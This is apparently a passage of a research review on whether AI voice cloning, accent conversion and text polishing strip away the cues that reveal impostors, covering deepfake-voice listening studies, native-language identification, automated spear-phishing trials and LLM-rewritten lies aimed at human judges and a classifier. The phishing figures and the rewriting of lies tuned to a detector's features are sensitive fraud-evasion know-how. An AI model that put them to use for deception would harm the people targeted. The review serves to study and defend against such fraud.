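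In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged real recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. They recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in a similar game in 2021. But the share of real recordings they recognised as real fell from 73% to 64%, and the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.0. Players caught only 61% of the fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to get.

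Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recorded speech in general. Another possible explanation is that better fakes in the 2026 game made the real voices in it sound less real, even if the players were no more suspicious of the calls they got at home. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were less convincing AI ones, but only 62% when the others were clones.

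People may also hear a difference without recognising it as a sign of AI. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark any part of a recording they thought was synthetic. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance, but they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity.

It is unclear whether knowing a language well helps listeners detect AI voices. Native English speakers had no significant advantage in Müller and Choong's game. But in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners, who were right 59% of the time overall, did better in their native language.

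All of these experiments test whether listeners can tell that a voice is artificial, whereas a sentry or a recruiter may want to know where the speaker comes from. A listener can recognise a voice as AI without knowing who is behind it, or miss the AI but notice that the vowels are wrong for Leeds. Accents have received little attention in this research. Of the twelve studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), only one had examined the effect of a speaker's dialect.

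### Whether cloning flattens regional accents

Many artificial voices sound alike because developers have trained them largely on North American and southern English speech, according to the BBC's *New AI voice tool trained to copy British regional accents*. A system trained this way might pull a regional accent towards the standard one. That would remove a clue to the speaker's origin without the user asking, much as a grammar tool can remove traces of a first language. It would also make it harder for an impostor to fake a regional accent, such as a Glaswegian one.

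Some evidence suggests that voice cloning flattens accents. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners thought the clones of the accented speakers sounded less like the originals than the clones of the standard speakers did. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that cloning weakened the accents, but they did not ask listeners how strong the accents were. They also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' broad dialect region to keep familiarity from affecting the results, although those listeners were the most likely to notice a weakened accent.

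A voice clone can be easier to understand than the original speaker and still keep the speaker's accent. Dolan (2026), in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, reports that Patti Adank and Han Wang cloned the voices of ten speakers from different regions of England. Listeners correctly identified 67.5% of the clones' words through background noise, compared with 54.1% of the originals', but rated the clones' regional accents as slightly stronger.

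The effect probably depends on the system and the accent. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) tested two commercial voice services and found that their performance varied across five regional accents of English. The British company Synthesia spent a year collecting regional UK voices to train a better cloning tool, so any flattening of accents found in older systems may not appear in newer ones.

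### Local listeners and AI voices

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, came closest to testing AI accents on the people who speak them. For *Eh?* (2025), he recorded men speaking Scottish Standard English and Dundonian, the local dialect, and used AI to give each man a new voice. One phrase, "The dog had five puppies", became "The doag had fev puppies" in Dundonian. A hundred mostly Scottish listeners and a hundred from southern and eastern England then judged whether each voice was human or AI.

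According to the local site Dundee Culture, the Scots were right 57% of the time and the English 52%. The Scottish group was no better at telling human from AI voices in Dundonian than in the standard accent. But it leaned towards answering "human", mainly on the Dundonian clips. Kirk's explanation is that people don't expect a machine to speak their dialect when speech technology has never used or understood it.

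A local accent can make local listeners more trusting of an AI voice, but in the experiments with human mimics, local people in several places were better than outsiders at detecting a fake accent. These results are compatible because Kirk's AI voices were based on genuine Dundonian speech, so his listeners had no false accent to detect. *Eh?* does not show whether they would have detected one.

Kirk later told listeners that AI can now speak in their own accent. According to Quinn, in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, this roughly doubled how often they recognised synthetic voices, whereas a general warning to be careful had no effect. The information could have made listeners more likely to answer "AI" for every voice, including those of real Dundonians, much as warnings about lying make people disbelieve more truths. Quinn does not report how often listeners wrongly called real voices AI.

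An accent can influence people even when they know the voice is artificial. In *AI-ccent judgements*, Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff (2026) told 40 British and American listeners that all 16 voices they would hear were AI-generated. The listeners still rated the Yorkshire voices as the most trustworthy and the standard southern British voices as the most professional. Labelling a voice as AI may therefore not cancel the advantage of choosing the right accent.

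### The missing experiment on accent conversion

Accent conversion changes a speaker's accent while trying to keep the words and the voice. Developers usually test it by asking listeners to rate how close the result is to the target accent. *AccentCanvas* (2026) converts speech towards an American accent and from American English into foreign accents. Listeners rated it above the competing systems in both directions. But when it added a foreign accent, a speech-recognition program got 17.1% of the words wrong, compared with 5.8% and 6.5% for two competitors.

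One of those competitors moved speakers further from an American accent than *AccentCanvas* did, but didn't get as close to the requested foreign accent. An impostor could likewise sound less foreign without sounding local. A recruiter may be satisfied if an applicant no longer sounds foreign, but if he claims to have grown up in Leeds, someone from there would expect him to sound local.

Ratings also depend on who is listening. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), people who shared a speaker's accent rated real recordings no more natural than other listeners did, but they gave higher naturalness ratings across the full set of clips, which included synthetic speech. Most of the listeners were American, so the systems may have been better at American accents. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that native listeners are especially critical.

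No published study seems to have tested AI-converted accents on native listeners the way Goodman and colleagues tested human mimics. There also seems to be no published study of how listeners judge live conversion, which a job applicant would need in an interview.

Such an experiment could reuse the seven accents and the same sentences, with four kinds of clip for each accent:

- native speakers, unaltered
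- outsiders imitating the accent unaided
- outsiders whose speech AI has converted into the accent
- native speakers whose speech has gone through the same software

The converted native speakers serve as a control, since a Glaswegian might reject a converted outsider only because the recording sounds processed. If she rejected converted Glaswegians just as often, the software would have removed whatever she used to recognise outsiders. If she rejected the outsiders more often, the software would have left some of their original accent or made mistakes that a local can hear.

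Each listener should judge all seven accents, which would also test Goodman's explanation of the regional differences. Listeners should say separately whether the speaker comes from the place in question and whether AI has altered the voice. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% with human mimics to 65% with outsiders whose voices AI has converted would take at least 325 judgments of each kind of fake. If every listener judged a dozen of each, the study would need about 30 native listeners per accent, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike.

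A second stage could replace the recordings with short live calls in which the listener can ask anything. The software would have to keep up with the conversation, and the outsider would have to choose his own words. Even if the software pronounced "dog" as a Dundonian would, he would still need to know which word a Dundonian would have used, and where in Dundee he is supposed to have gone to school.

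## Measurements of what AI editing removes from text

In writing, an impostor can let an AI system choose all his words. To measure how much evidence of a writer's origin remains after editing, researchers run a computer model on edited and unedited versions of the same text and count how often it correctly identifies where the writer comes from. The usual test is native language identification, which infers a writer's first language from text written in a second. Cybercrime investigators can use it on anonymous messages.

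### First languages in learners' essays

Uluslu and colleagues ran this test on 450 essays by learners of English, 50 for each of nine first languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. The essays averaged 193 words. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a forensic linguist and pick the writer's first language from the nine or answer "other". Guessing at random among the nine would be right 11% of the time. They masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words so that the model couldn't identify a writer's language from, for example, a mention of Mumbai. They then repeated the test with a Chinese model, Qwen3.6-Plus.

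| Version of the essay | GPT-4o correct | Qwen3.6-Plus correct | GPT-4o's average confidence in its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 75.6% | 92% |
| Minimal correction by human experts | 85.1% | 65.6% | 87% |
| Minimal correction by software | 84.2% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Fluency editing | 64.9% | 44.0% | 74% |
| Paraphrase | 28.7% | 25.3% | 56% |

GPT-4o lost only four or five percentage points after minimal correction, so it was not relying mainly on mistakes. Qwen lost ten points, which suggests that it relied on them more. The large losses came with heavier editing. Compared with the experts' corrections, the fluency edit changed about a quarter of the words and the paraphrase more than half.

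The essay by the Hindi speaker who wrote about searching "the way how to learn english" shows what each level of editing removes. Minimal correction fixed articles, prepositions and verb endings, so that "most of learners searches" became "most learners search". It left much that no native speaker would write, including a claim that English "is known as across word". Fluency editing removed that too, but kept the writer's habit of introducing statements with "As we know" and literal expressions such as learning "to live well in this world". GPT-4o still identified the writer's native language as Hindi. The paraphrase dropped one "As we know" and changed living well to "navigating the world effectively", after which GPT-4o's answer was Chinese, with low confidence.

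"As we know" is correct English, so a tool that only corrects grammar should leave it in. The phrase presents whatever follows as shared knowledge, and Uluslu and colleagues suggest that its repetition may reflect how some South Asian schools teach essay writing. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of one essay. Deleting the phrase and changing nothing else would have shown whether GPT-4o's answer depended on it.

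Even after paraphrasing, GPT-4o was right well over twice as often as random guessing. Much of that accuracy came from three languages. It identified 48% of the Spanish speakers, 46% of the Hindi speakers and 40% of the Chinese speakers, but an average of about 21% for the other six languages. The Spanish figure probably overstates what the model could detect, because GPT-4o tended to answer "Spanish" when it was unsure. Qwen did the same with "Chinese". Uluslu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data links generic learner English with the largest groups of learners.

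GPT-4o's results for Hindi and Chinese may reflect real traces in the text. Paraphrasing left some sentence structures unchanged and kept the writers' subject matter. An anecdote about a family custom can point to a country even if the researchers have masked every name.

On paraphrased essays, GPT-4o's average confidence was 56%, about twice its accuracy. An investigator could easily trust such a model's answers too much, because it would often name the wrong country with fairly high confidence.

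These figures don't measure how often a person would notice signs of the writer's native language. Few bank customers know how a Turkish speaker's English differs from an Italian's. A customer who relies on mistakes may lose her only clue after minimal correction, when GPT-4o still identifies the native language of 84% of the writers. She also wants to know whether the message comes from her bank, not which language the writer grew up speaking, and a recruiter wants to know whether an applicant really grew up in Leeds. None of the 450 essays was by a native English speaker, so the experiment can't show how often a paraphrased essay would pass as a native speaker's.

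### Academic abstracts before and after language models

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for the same loss in published writing. ("L1" means first language.) They collected abstracts of computational linguistics papers by speakers of French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, American English and British English, with 400 abstracts from each of three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. The second period begins in the year Google introduced neural machine translation, which is much more fluent than earlier software, and the third in the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

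Utami and Sasano trained two models to identify authors' first languages. The better model's accuracy fell from 0.728 in the earliest period to 0.650 in the middle one and 0.633 in the latest, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the other model showed the same pattern. Most of the loss therefore came before large language models were widely used, around the time neural translation spread.

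Language models may still remove a lot from the text they edit. Utami and Sasano cite an estimate that language models have modified 22% of computer science writing. Suppose editing affected 22% of the latest abstracts and lowered accuracy on those by 0.2, roughly the drop when the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite abstracts from the middle period. Accuracy across all the latest abstracts would fall by only about 0.04, and a comparison of 400 abstracts with another 400 would often miss a change that small.

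The comparison between periods has other weaknesses. The researchers estimated each author's first language from names and affiliations, so they could mislabel someone with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States. Research topics also changed over the years. The training abstracts ended in 2021, which could make the models less accurate on later ones. However, accuracy had already fallen in the middle period, which overlaps with the training data.

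The results also varied by language. Utami and Sasano scored each language using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a language's abstracts or wrongly assigns others to it. With the better model, the score for Japanese fell from 0.758 to 0.462 and the score for Korean fell from 0.784 to 0.628. The score for Chinese hardly changed with that model and rose from 0.812 to 0.885 with the other. The score for French fell slightly with one model and rose with the other.

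Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese AI systems, which may smooth English differently, but they have no data on which tools the authors used. Subject matter could be another reason. Utami and Sasano don't report masking any words, as Uluslu and colleagues did, so a paper on splitting Chinese text into words could reveal its authors' language however good its English was. If researchers in Japan moved from papers about Japanese to papers about language models in general, that shift, rather than writing tools, could explain part of the Japanese decline.

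The rewriting experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares each abstract with an edited version of itself. Three AI models rewrote the abstracts in response to three requests, ranging from proofreading to raising the text to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model judged text that it had rewritten. For abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the average F1 score fell from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the models. Recent abstracts, whose authors may already have used AI, still lost a third or more of their score. Utami and Sasano averaged the results over the three requests, which hides any difference between proofreading and full rewriting. They regard the results as an upper bound because researchers seldom give AI a whole abstract.

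This experiment comes closer to the recruiter's question because some of the authors were native speakers. Among the oldest abstracts, the better model labelled 70% of those by Americans "American", and its scores imply that it gave the same label to about 7% of the others. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the figures rose to 77% and about 22%. An American's abstract was therefore about eleven times as likely as anyone else's to get the label before rewriting, and three and a half times as likely after. The share of British authors the model recognised fell from 56% to 11%.

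The model still labeled about 78% of the rewritten abstracts by non-Americans as non-American, though not necessarily with the correct origin. It also overused the label "Korean" on the rewritten abstracts, applying it to about 86 of the 400, compared with 47 of the originals.

Neither research team trained a model on edited text and tested it again, so some of the loss they measured may come from tells that changed rather than disappeared.

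### What polishing does to tone

Chen and Chen did retrain their readers, but on signals unrelated to origin. They treat polishing as a channel between a sender and a reader. A sender in some state, such as anger, writes a message, an AI system rewrites it, and the reader estimates the sender's state from the rewritten version. People had already rated the original messages for qualities such as hostility, politeness and irony. The researchers calculated how closely a trained model's estimates matched those ratings before and after polishing, and took the ratio as the share of the signal that survived.

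They asked four fairly small models to "polish this message before I send it". The results depended heavily on the model.

| Signal | Share kept by Qwen3-14B, which changed 10% of the text | Share kept by Llama-3.1-8B, which changed 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% |
| Politeness | 97% | 67% |
| Distress | 101% | 86% |
| Emotional intensity | 98% | 93% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% |
| Topic | 99% | 98% |

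(Shares above 100% mean the reader did slightly better on the polished messages.) Across all the models and requests, for each tenth of a message that changed, the toxicity signal fell by about 10 points and the politeness signal by about 8, but the irony and topic signals fell by less than one point. When Chen and Chen asked these two models to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, at least 98% of every social signal remained. Asking for a more professional tone removed the most, leaving 28% of the toxicity signal in Llama's rewrites.

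Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any. Rewording alone was not enough to cause such a loss, since translating messages into German and back changed 21% of the text but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal. The loss came from removing what a style guide would call bad writing, which in these messages was also what made the hostility visible.

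Chen and Chen's 39% recovery from retraining comes from this test. Llama's polishing lowered the correlation between the reader's toxicity estimates and the human ratings from 0.83 to 0.35, and retraining raised it to 0.53. Chen and Chen also told an AI reader that a language model had polished a message and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. This recovered only 6% of the loss, so knowing that a message is polished helps little if the reader has never learned what polishing does.

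The loss also affects some senders more than others. In a simulation where half of the senders polished their messages, a reader who ranked everyone by hostility placed 73% of the most hostile unaided writers in the top tenth, but only 6% of the equally hostile writers who had used Llama.

These findings concern hostility, not deceit. A fraudster posing as a bank is polite from the start, and a calm message can be a lie. The topic survived editing, which fits the earlier point that correcting an account doesn't supply its missing details. Heavier rewriting might supply some, because Llama's professional versions were typically 50% longer than the originals.

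### Age, gender and political party

An impostor may lie about his age or sex as well as his country. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested whether such traits can still be predicted from a text after an AI system rewrites it. They gathered writing by people whose traits they knew, trained models to predict the traits from the originals, and ran the same models on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini. The F1 score fell by about six points on average. The models were not much better than guessing on the originals, so the last column of the table gives the share of their lead over guessing that they lost.

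| Trait | Score on originals | Score on rewritten texts | Score from guessing | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

After rewriting, the models also more often classified writers as older, male or Democratic, and they frequently labelled Republicans as Democrats. For an impostor, the direction of these shifts matters as much as the loss of identifying marks. A fifty-year-old man posing as a student online would want to hide his age, but rewriting could make him sound even older.

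Sourati and colleagues then checked which words still correlated with which traits. People who care strongly about moral purity used more religious words, and that link was as strong after rewriting as before. Women's greater use of negative emotional words mostly disappeared. Some other losses they report are doubtful. They count the link between extraversion and pronouns as erased, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

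The models had learned only from original texts. As Chen and Chen point out, the results therefore can't separate a shift from a collapse.

### Dialect and local references

Dialect also signals a writer's origin, and language models tend to replace it with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets in African American English and on standard American versions of the same tweets. The test gave each model the start of a tweet and two possible continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six ranked "I'm going to stay in my room" above "Imma stay in my room". All six generally favoured the standard continuation even when the preceding text was in dialect. Sentence structure triggered this tendency most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

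The test measures which continuation a model gives a higher probability, not how an editing tool changes a finished message. It suggests the direction in which a tool will shift text unless instructed otherwise, but not how far.

ChatGPT doesn't always produce the variety of English a user requests. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a complaint that it often slips back into American English after being asked to keep to British English. When asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, ChatGPT-4 overdid the local features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language. An impostor posing as Nigerian would have had a text that looked right to an outsider, but perhaps not to a Nigerian academic. Both examples are single cases, not measurements.

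AI can also affect what people write about. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short texts on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. About half saw AI suggestions for the next few words as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals. The Indian participants took about 53% of their text from the suggestions and the Americans 42%. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style.

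A tool that edits a finished essay about Diwali will normally leave Diwali in it, which is one reason models can still tell where some paraphrased essays come from. Autocomplete can remove the local reference before the writer types it, for example by suggesting "Christmas" after "my favourite festival is". However, the autocomplete model did switch to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context, and Indian writers often changed its suggestions.

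### Whether text shows that someone is lying

All the signals so far concern the writer's identity or mood. AI editing can remove evidence of lying only if the text contained some. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) doubt that deceptive texts usually contain such evidence.

The researchers define a deceptive text as one that contradicts what its author believes, whether or not it is factually correct. In their later experiments, one in German and one in English, each participant chose from ten statements the one they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite. Someone who knows that camels' humps store fat might have to argue that they store water. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public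 forum. These two experiments and an earlier German collection produced 2,803 texts in total.

Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying, such as fewer words, fewer uses of "I", more negative emotion and vaguer language. Velutharambath and colleagues measured a wide range of these signs, and none correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. Some correlations were significant in four older English datasets, but they were weak, and different signs correlated with deception in different datasets. Higher scores on a standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in two datasets of opinions, but with lying in a dataset of everyday statements and another of personal plans.

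Models trained on labelled examples did well on some of the older datasets, scoring almost 0.8 on one collection of opinions. On the new collections, they did about as well as guessing. Larger language models, including GPT-4o, did not do substantially better. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier systems had mostly learned quirks of how researchers collected the texts. If they are right, the 74.4% average accuracy that Pfründer and colleagues cite for such systems is weak evidence of how well the systems would detect a new kind of lie.

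The experiment is a hard, perhaps unfair, test of lie cues. Arguing that camels store water in their humps is more like taking part in a school debate than giving a false alibi. The writer has no event to remember or invent, so a lack of sights, sounds and times can't separate honest texts from dishonest ones. The stakes were also low, since everyone received the bonus and nobody faced consequences for lying. The results are evidence against a style of lying that shows in any text, but they don't show whether an invented account of a burglary differs from a true one.

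Results were similar in German and English, but other research that Velutharambath and colleagues review suggests that some lie cues depend on culture. Liars from individualistic cultures use "I" and "me" less than honest people do, while liars from more collectivistic cultures use them more. People using a second language may also give simpler and less detailed accounts even when they are telling the truth. A reader needs to know something about the writer's background to interpret these cues, and AI editing can remove the clues to that background while leaving the pronouns in place. Llama-3.1-8B removed the profanity from most of Chen and Chen's messages but removed first-person pronouns from only 5% of the messages that had them.

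## Reading experiments on phishing messages and lies rewritten by AI

A computer model can find traces of a writer's first language that no bank customer would see. The customer's protection against phishing depends on what she notices while reading her email and what she does about it.

### How people caught phishing before AI

The sender of a phishing email poses as someone the reader trusts to get her to click a link, send money or give away a password. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had spotted in their own inboxes. The experts first assumed each email was genuine and tried to work out how it related to their lives. As they read, they noticed small things that seemed off, and these added up until something, usually a link requiring action, made them think of phishing. They became suspicious only then, and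 looked for technical evidence, such as where the link really led, to confirm that the email was phishing. Once they had that evidence, they deleted or reported the email.

On this account, bad spelling is one of several oddities that can make a reader suspicious, and the reader needs other evidence to confirm the suspicion. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) examines whether ordinary people detect phishing in the same way. The researchers asked 297 Americans without technical expertise to recall one suspicious email and answer questions about it.

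| What people said about the email | Share |
|---|---|
| It arrived unexpectedly | 95% |
| It seemed different from the emails they usually got | 86% |
| A request to do something stood out | 76% |
| The topic stood out | 52% |
| Links stood out | 44% |
| Mistakes or poor quality stood out | 41% |
| Unexpected typos or similar problems made the text feel off | 32% |
| The text contained something strange for an email of its kind | 28% |

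Language errors mattered to many of these readers, but far more mentioned that they weren't expecting the email or that the sender wanted something from them. A fraudster can use AI to correct the errors, but he still needs to know what a customer has ordered to send her a parcel message she would expect.

One person in the survey recognised a fake at once because it claimed to be from a company that paid them for their services, but asked them to pay the company. Another received a fraud alert with a different phone number from the one they had on file for the firm. They called it but were reluctant to answer questions. They then called the firm on a number they already knew and found that the alert was genuine but poorly put together.

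The survey probably exaggerates the importance of spelling errors, because people could describe only emails they had come to suspect, not the well-written ones that fooled them. Many genuine emails are unexpected too, but nobody described those in the same way, so the survey can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for this or any of the other signs.

In *Peering into the Phish Bowl*, Neil, Dawkins and colleagues (2023) examined 59 real phishing emails that three American colleges and universities had published as warnings, and found irregular spelling or grammar in 50 of them (85%). That is about twice the share of people in the survey who remembered mistakes or poor quality. The survey concerned different emails, but the gap suggests that readers overlook many errors that a researcher would find. This study also lacks a comparison with genuine email. If 10% of genuine emails contained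 such irregularities, an error would have a likelihood ratio of 8.5, but if 40% did, the ratio would be only 2.1.

Wash doubts that noticing oddities is the difficult part. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), he points out that people often get odd but genuine emails, so they are used to explaining oddities away. Almost everyone he talked to had noticed several problems in the fake email, but they also needed to remember that phishing exists. Those who remembered usually contacted the supposed sender or asked someone else, and they reached the right answer without any technical skill. In the survey, 73% of people had taken at least one step to investigate.

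If Wash is right, polishing a phishing email makes it more effective because the reader has one less reason to think of phishing. The size of this effect depends on how many other reasons remain, which a survey of remembered emails can't measure.

### Two phishing trials

Sending people fake phishing emails and counting the clicks gets closer to an answer. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) did this with 112 university volunteers who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Every email offered a Starbucks gift card. One group got an existing scam email, and another got one that GPT-4 had written from a short request. The researchers wrote the third group's email themselves using the V-Triad, a set of rules drawn from real phishing emails. The rules require a message to look credible, fit the reader's circumstances and work as the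 reader expects. The fourth group's email combined GPT-4 with these rules.

A later trial of spear phishing, which is phishing that targets a particular person, used newer models and automated much more of the work. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for each volunteer's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to write a personalized email. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the AI's work before the email went out.

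| Trial | Email | What it used about the reader | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Existing scam email | A likely interest in Starbucks | 19–28% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | The same, plus a name | 30–44% |
| 2023 | Expert rules | The same, plus the university | 69–79% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 and expert rules | The same as for expert rules | 43–81% |
| Later | Adapted spam email | Being at a university | 12% |
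| Later | Human expert | A name and a likely interest in research | 54% |
| Later | AI alone | The person's own projects and interests | 54% |
| Later | AI with human corrections | The person's own projects and interests | 56% |

The 2023 results are ranges because 35 of the 112 volunteers never answered the follow-up message. The lower figures count everyone who didn't click as having resisted the email. The higher figures leave out people who neither clicked nor answered, since they may not have read their email.

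The table doesn't show how much good English helps a fraudster, because the emails differed in other ways too. In the 2023 trial, the researchers applied the expert rules by cleaning up the language, shortening the text, adding a logo and an unsubscribe link, and mentioning the reader's university. Any of these changes could have produced the extra clicks. GPT-4's email was also fluent but did much worse than the one that followed the rules, which suggests that fluency wasn't the main reason the rules worked.

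The comparison between the old scam email and GPT-4's comes closest to testing fluency. Both offered the same gift card from the same company. Among all volunteers, 30% clicked on GPT-4's email and 19% on the scam email, but with about 28 people in each group, the difference is three people. The emails also differed in wording and layout, so even a large difference wouldn't have shown that the grammar was responsible.

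The later trial has a similar problem. Its AI emails were fluent and highly personal, while the spam email was neither. The researchers had also toned down the spam email until email filters accepted it, which may have removed some of the oddities a reader would have noticed. The human expert's email was fluent but much less personal than the AI emails, since everyone in the group got the same offer to join a research project, yet it got just as many clicks. This might mean that fluency and a plausible offer are enough at a university, or it might mean very little, because with 24 people in the group, the true click rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

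The volunteers' explanations suggest that personalisation increased their trust. About 40% of those in the two AI groups said that the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the spam group. They praised the presentation, which included spelling and grammar, about equally for AI and human expert emails. But people don't always know why they trusted something, and few readers would think to mention the absence of spelling mistakes. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which better English would not change.

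In the same trial, 11 of the 24 expert emails had a formatting mistake that turned the last lines into one huge link. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. Only one person mentioned the mistake. Heiding and colleagues suggest that it may have made the link more noticeable, or made the email look like the work of an ordinary fallible person. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the mistake may have had no effect.

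A cleaner trial would use one message in four versions, with and without language errors and with and without personal details. The sender, offer, layout and everything else would stay the same. It would need about 290 people for each version it compared, more than either of these trials had in total, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 20% to 30%. It should also include genuine emails, because a reader who deletes every clumsy message would look very safe in a trial that contained only phishing.

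The clearest advantage of AI in the later trial was its low cost. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand. The automated tool did both for about four cents, and its profile of the target was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. By Herley's argument, a scammer can afford to target many more people at that cost, even if each email is no more convincing than an expert's.

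Heiding and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could recognise the emails as phishing. When asked how suspicious each email was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from the trial, more than half of which had got a click. It often cited the sender, as the volunteers did. The emails therefore still contained usable signs of phishing, but GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them, so detection depended heavily on the reader. Claude raised no false alarms on 18 genuine emails, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

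The comparison with the volunteers isn't quite fair, because the researchers had asked Claude to look for something suspicious, while the volunteers were reading their email. Several models did much worse when the researchers asked only what an email was for. Wash observed something similar in people, who are good at investigating once it occurs to them that an email might be phishing.

### Judging true and invented stories

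Good English in a phishing email hides who sent it. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used human judges to test whether AI can also hide the signs that a story is untrue.

Kleinberg and colleagues took 243 true stories and 262 invented ones from an existing collection. The people who wrote the true stories had described a memorable event from the past six months and summed it up in two or three sentences. The others had received only the summary and invented a story to fit it.

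In the first of two experiments, 981 people each judged ten stories. Some judged truthfulness directly, on a scale from completely deceptive to completely truthful. The rest rated only how detailed each story was, and the researchers treated more detail as a sign of truth. This method is meant to keep people from relying on poor cues or struggling to combine several. In earlier research by Verschuere and others, it was 65% to 70% accurate, compared with 50% to 52% for direct judgments.

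The researchers then had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented stories to seem truthful. In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote them for either human judges or a machine classifier, a program trained to sort true stories from invented ones. For human judges, the researchers told GPT-4o that the judges would treat detail as a sign of truth. For the classifier, they told it which words the classifier relied on most, such as "ago" and "recent", and the probability the classifier had assigned to the original story being true. All 302 human judges in this experiment used the detail rule.

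The table shows the difference between the average ratings of true and invented stories, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A positive number means people rated the true stories higher, and zero means the averages were equal.

| Version of the invented stories | Direct judgment | Detail rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to seem truthful | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten for people who look for detail | Not tested | −0.04 |
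| Rewritten for the classifier | Not tested | 0.36 |

Direct judgments were useless before any AI got involved. The −0.07 for unedited stories is no different from guessing, much like the 54% accuracy that people achieve in lie-detection experiments generally. AI rewriting therefore had no skill to destroy in people who were simply asked whether a story was true. (The paper's abstract presents the −0.07 as a result of rewriting aimed at people, but its tables show that it belongs to the unedited stories.)

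The detail rule had some accuracy for AI rewriting to remove, though not a lot. A difference of 0.30 means that if you picked one true and one invented story at random, the true one would get the higher rating about 58% of the time. That figure overstates how well a single reader would do, because each story's rating was an average from about three people.

This small advantage disappeared when GPT-4o rewrote the lies for people who look for detail, but it remained, at 0.36, when GPT-4o rewrote the same lies for the classifier. GPT-4o polished the stories in both cases, so the detail rule failed because of invented detail, not smoother prose alone.

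One invented story began with a trip to Italy, where the writer and "me wife" had rented a log cabin. In the first experiment, a version with added detail placed the cabin in a secluded area by a lake that shimmered in the moonlight, and the couple found old, faded brochures in a drawer. Heavier rewriting added these details, whereas a grammar checker would only have corrected "me wife".

The first experiment is weaker evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewriting the lies to seem truthful made the detail rule ineffective, but the fall from 0.30 to 0.21 is small. The lower figure failed their strict significance test but would have passed the more common one. They also told GPT-4-turbo to add only details that nobody could check, and concluded that this reduced both kinds of judgment to chance. But their figures for that version are inconsistent. The average ratings imply a difference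 of about 0.23 for the detail rule, while the paper gives 0.09.

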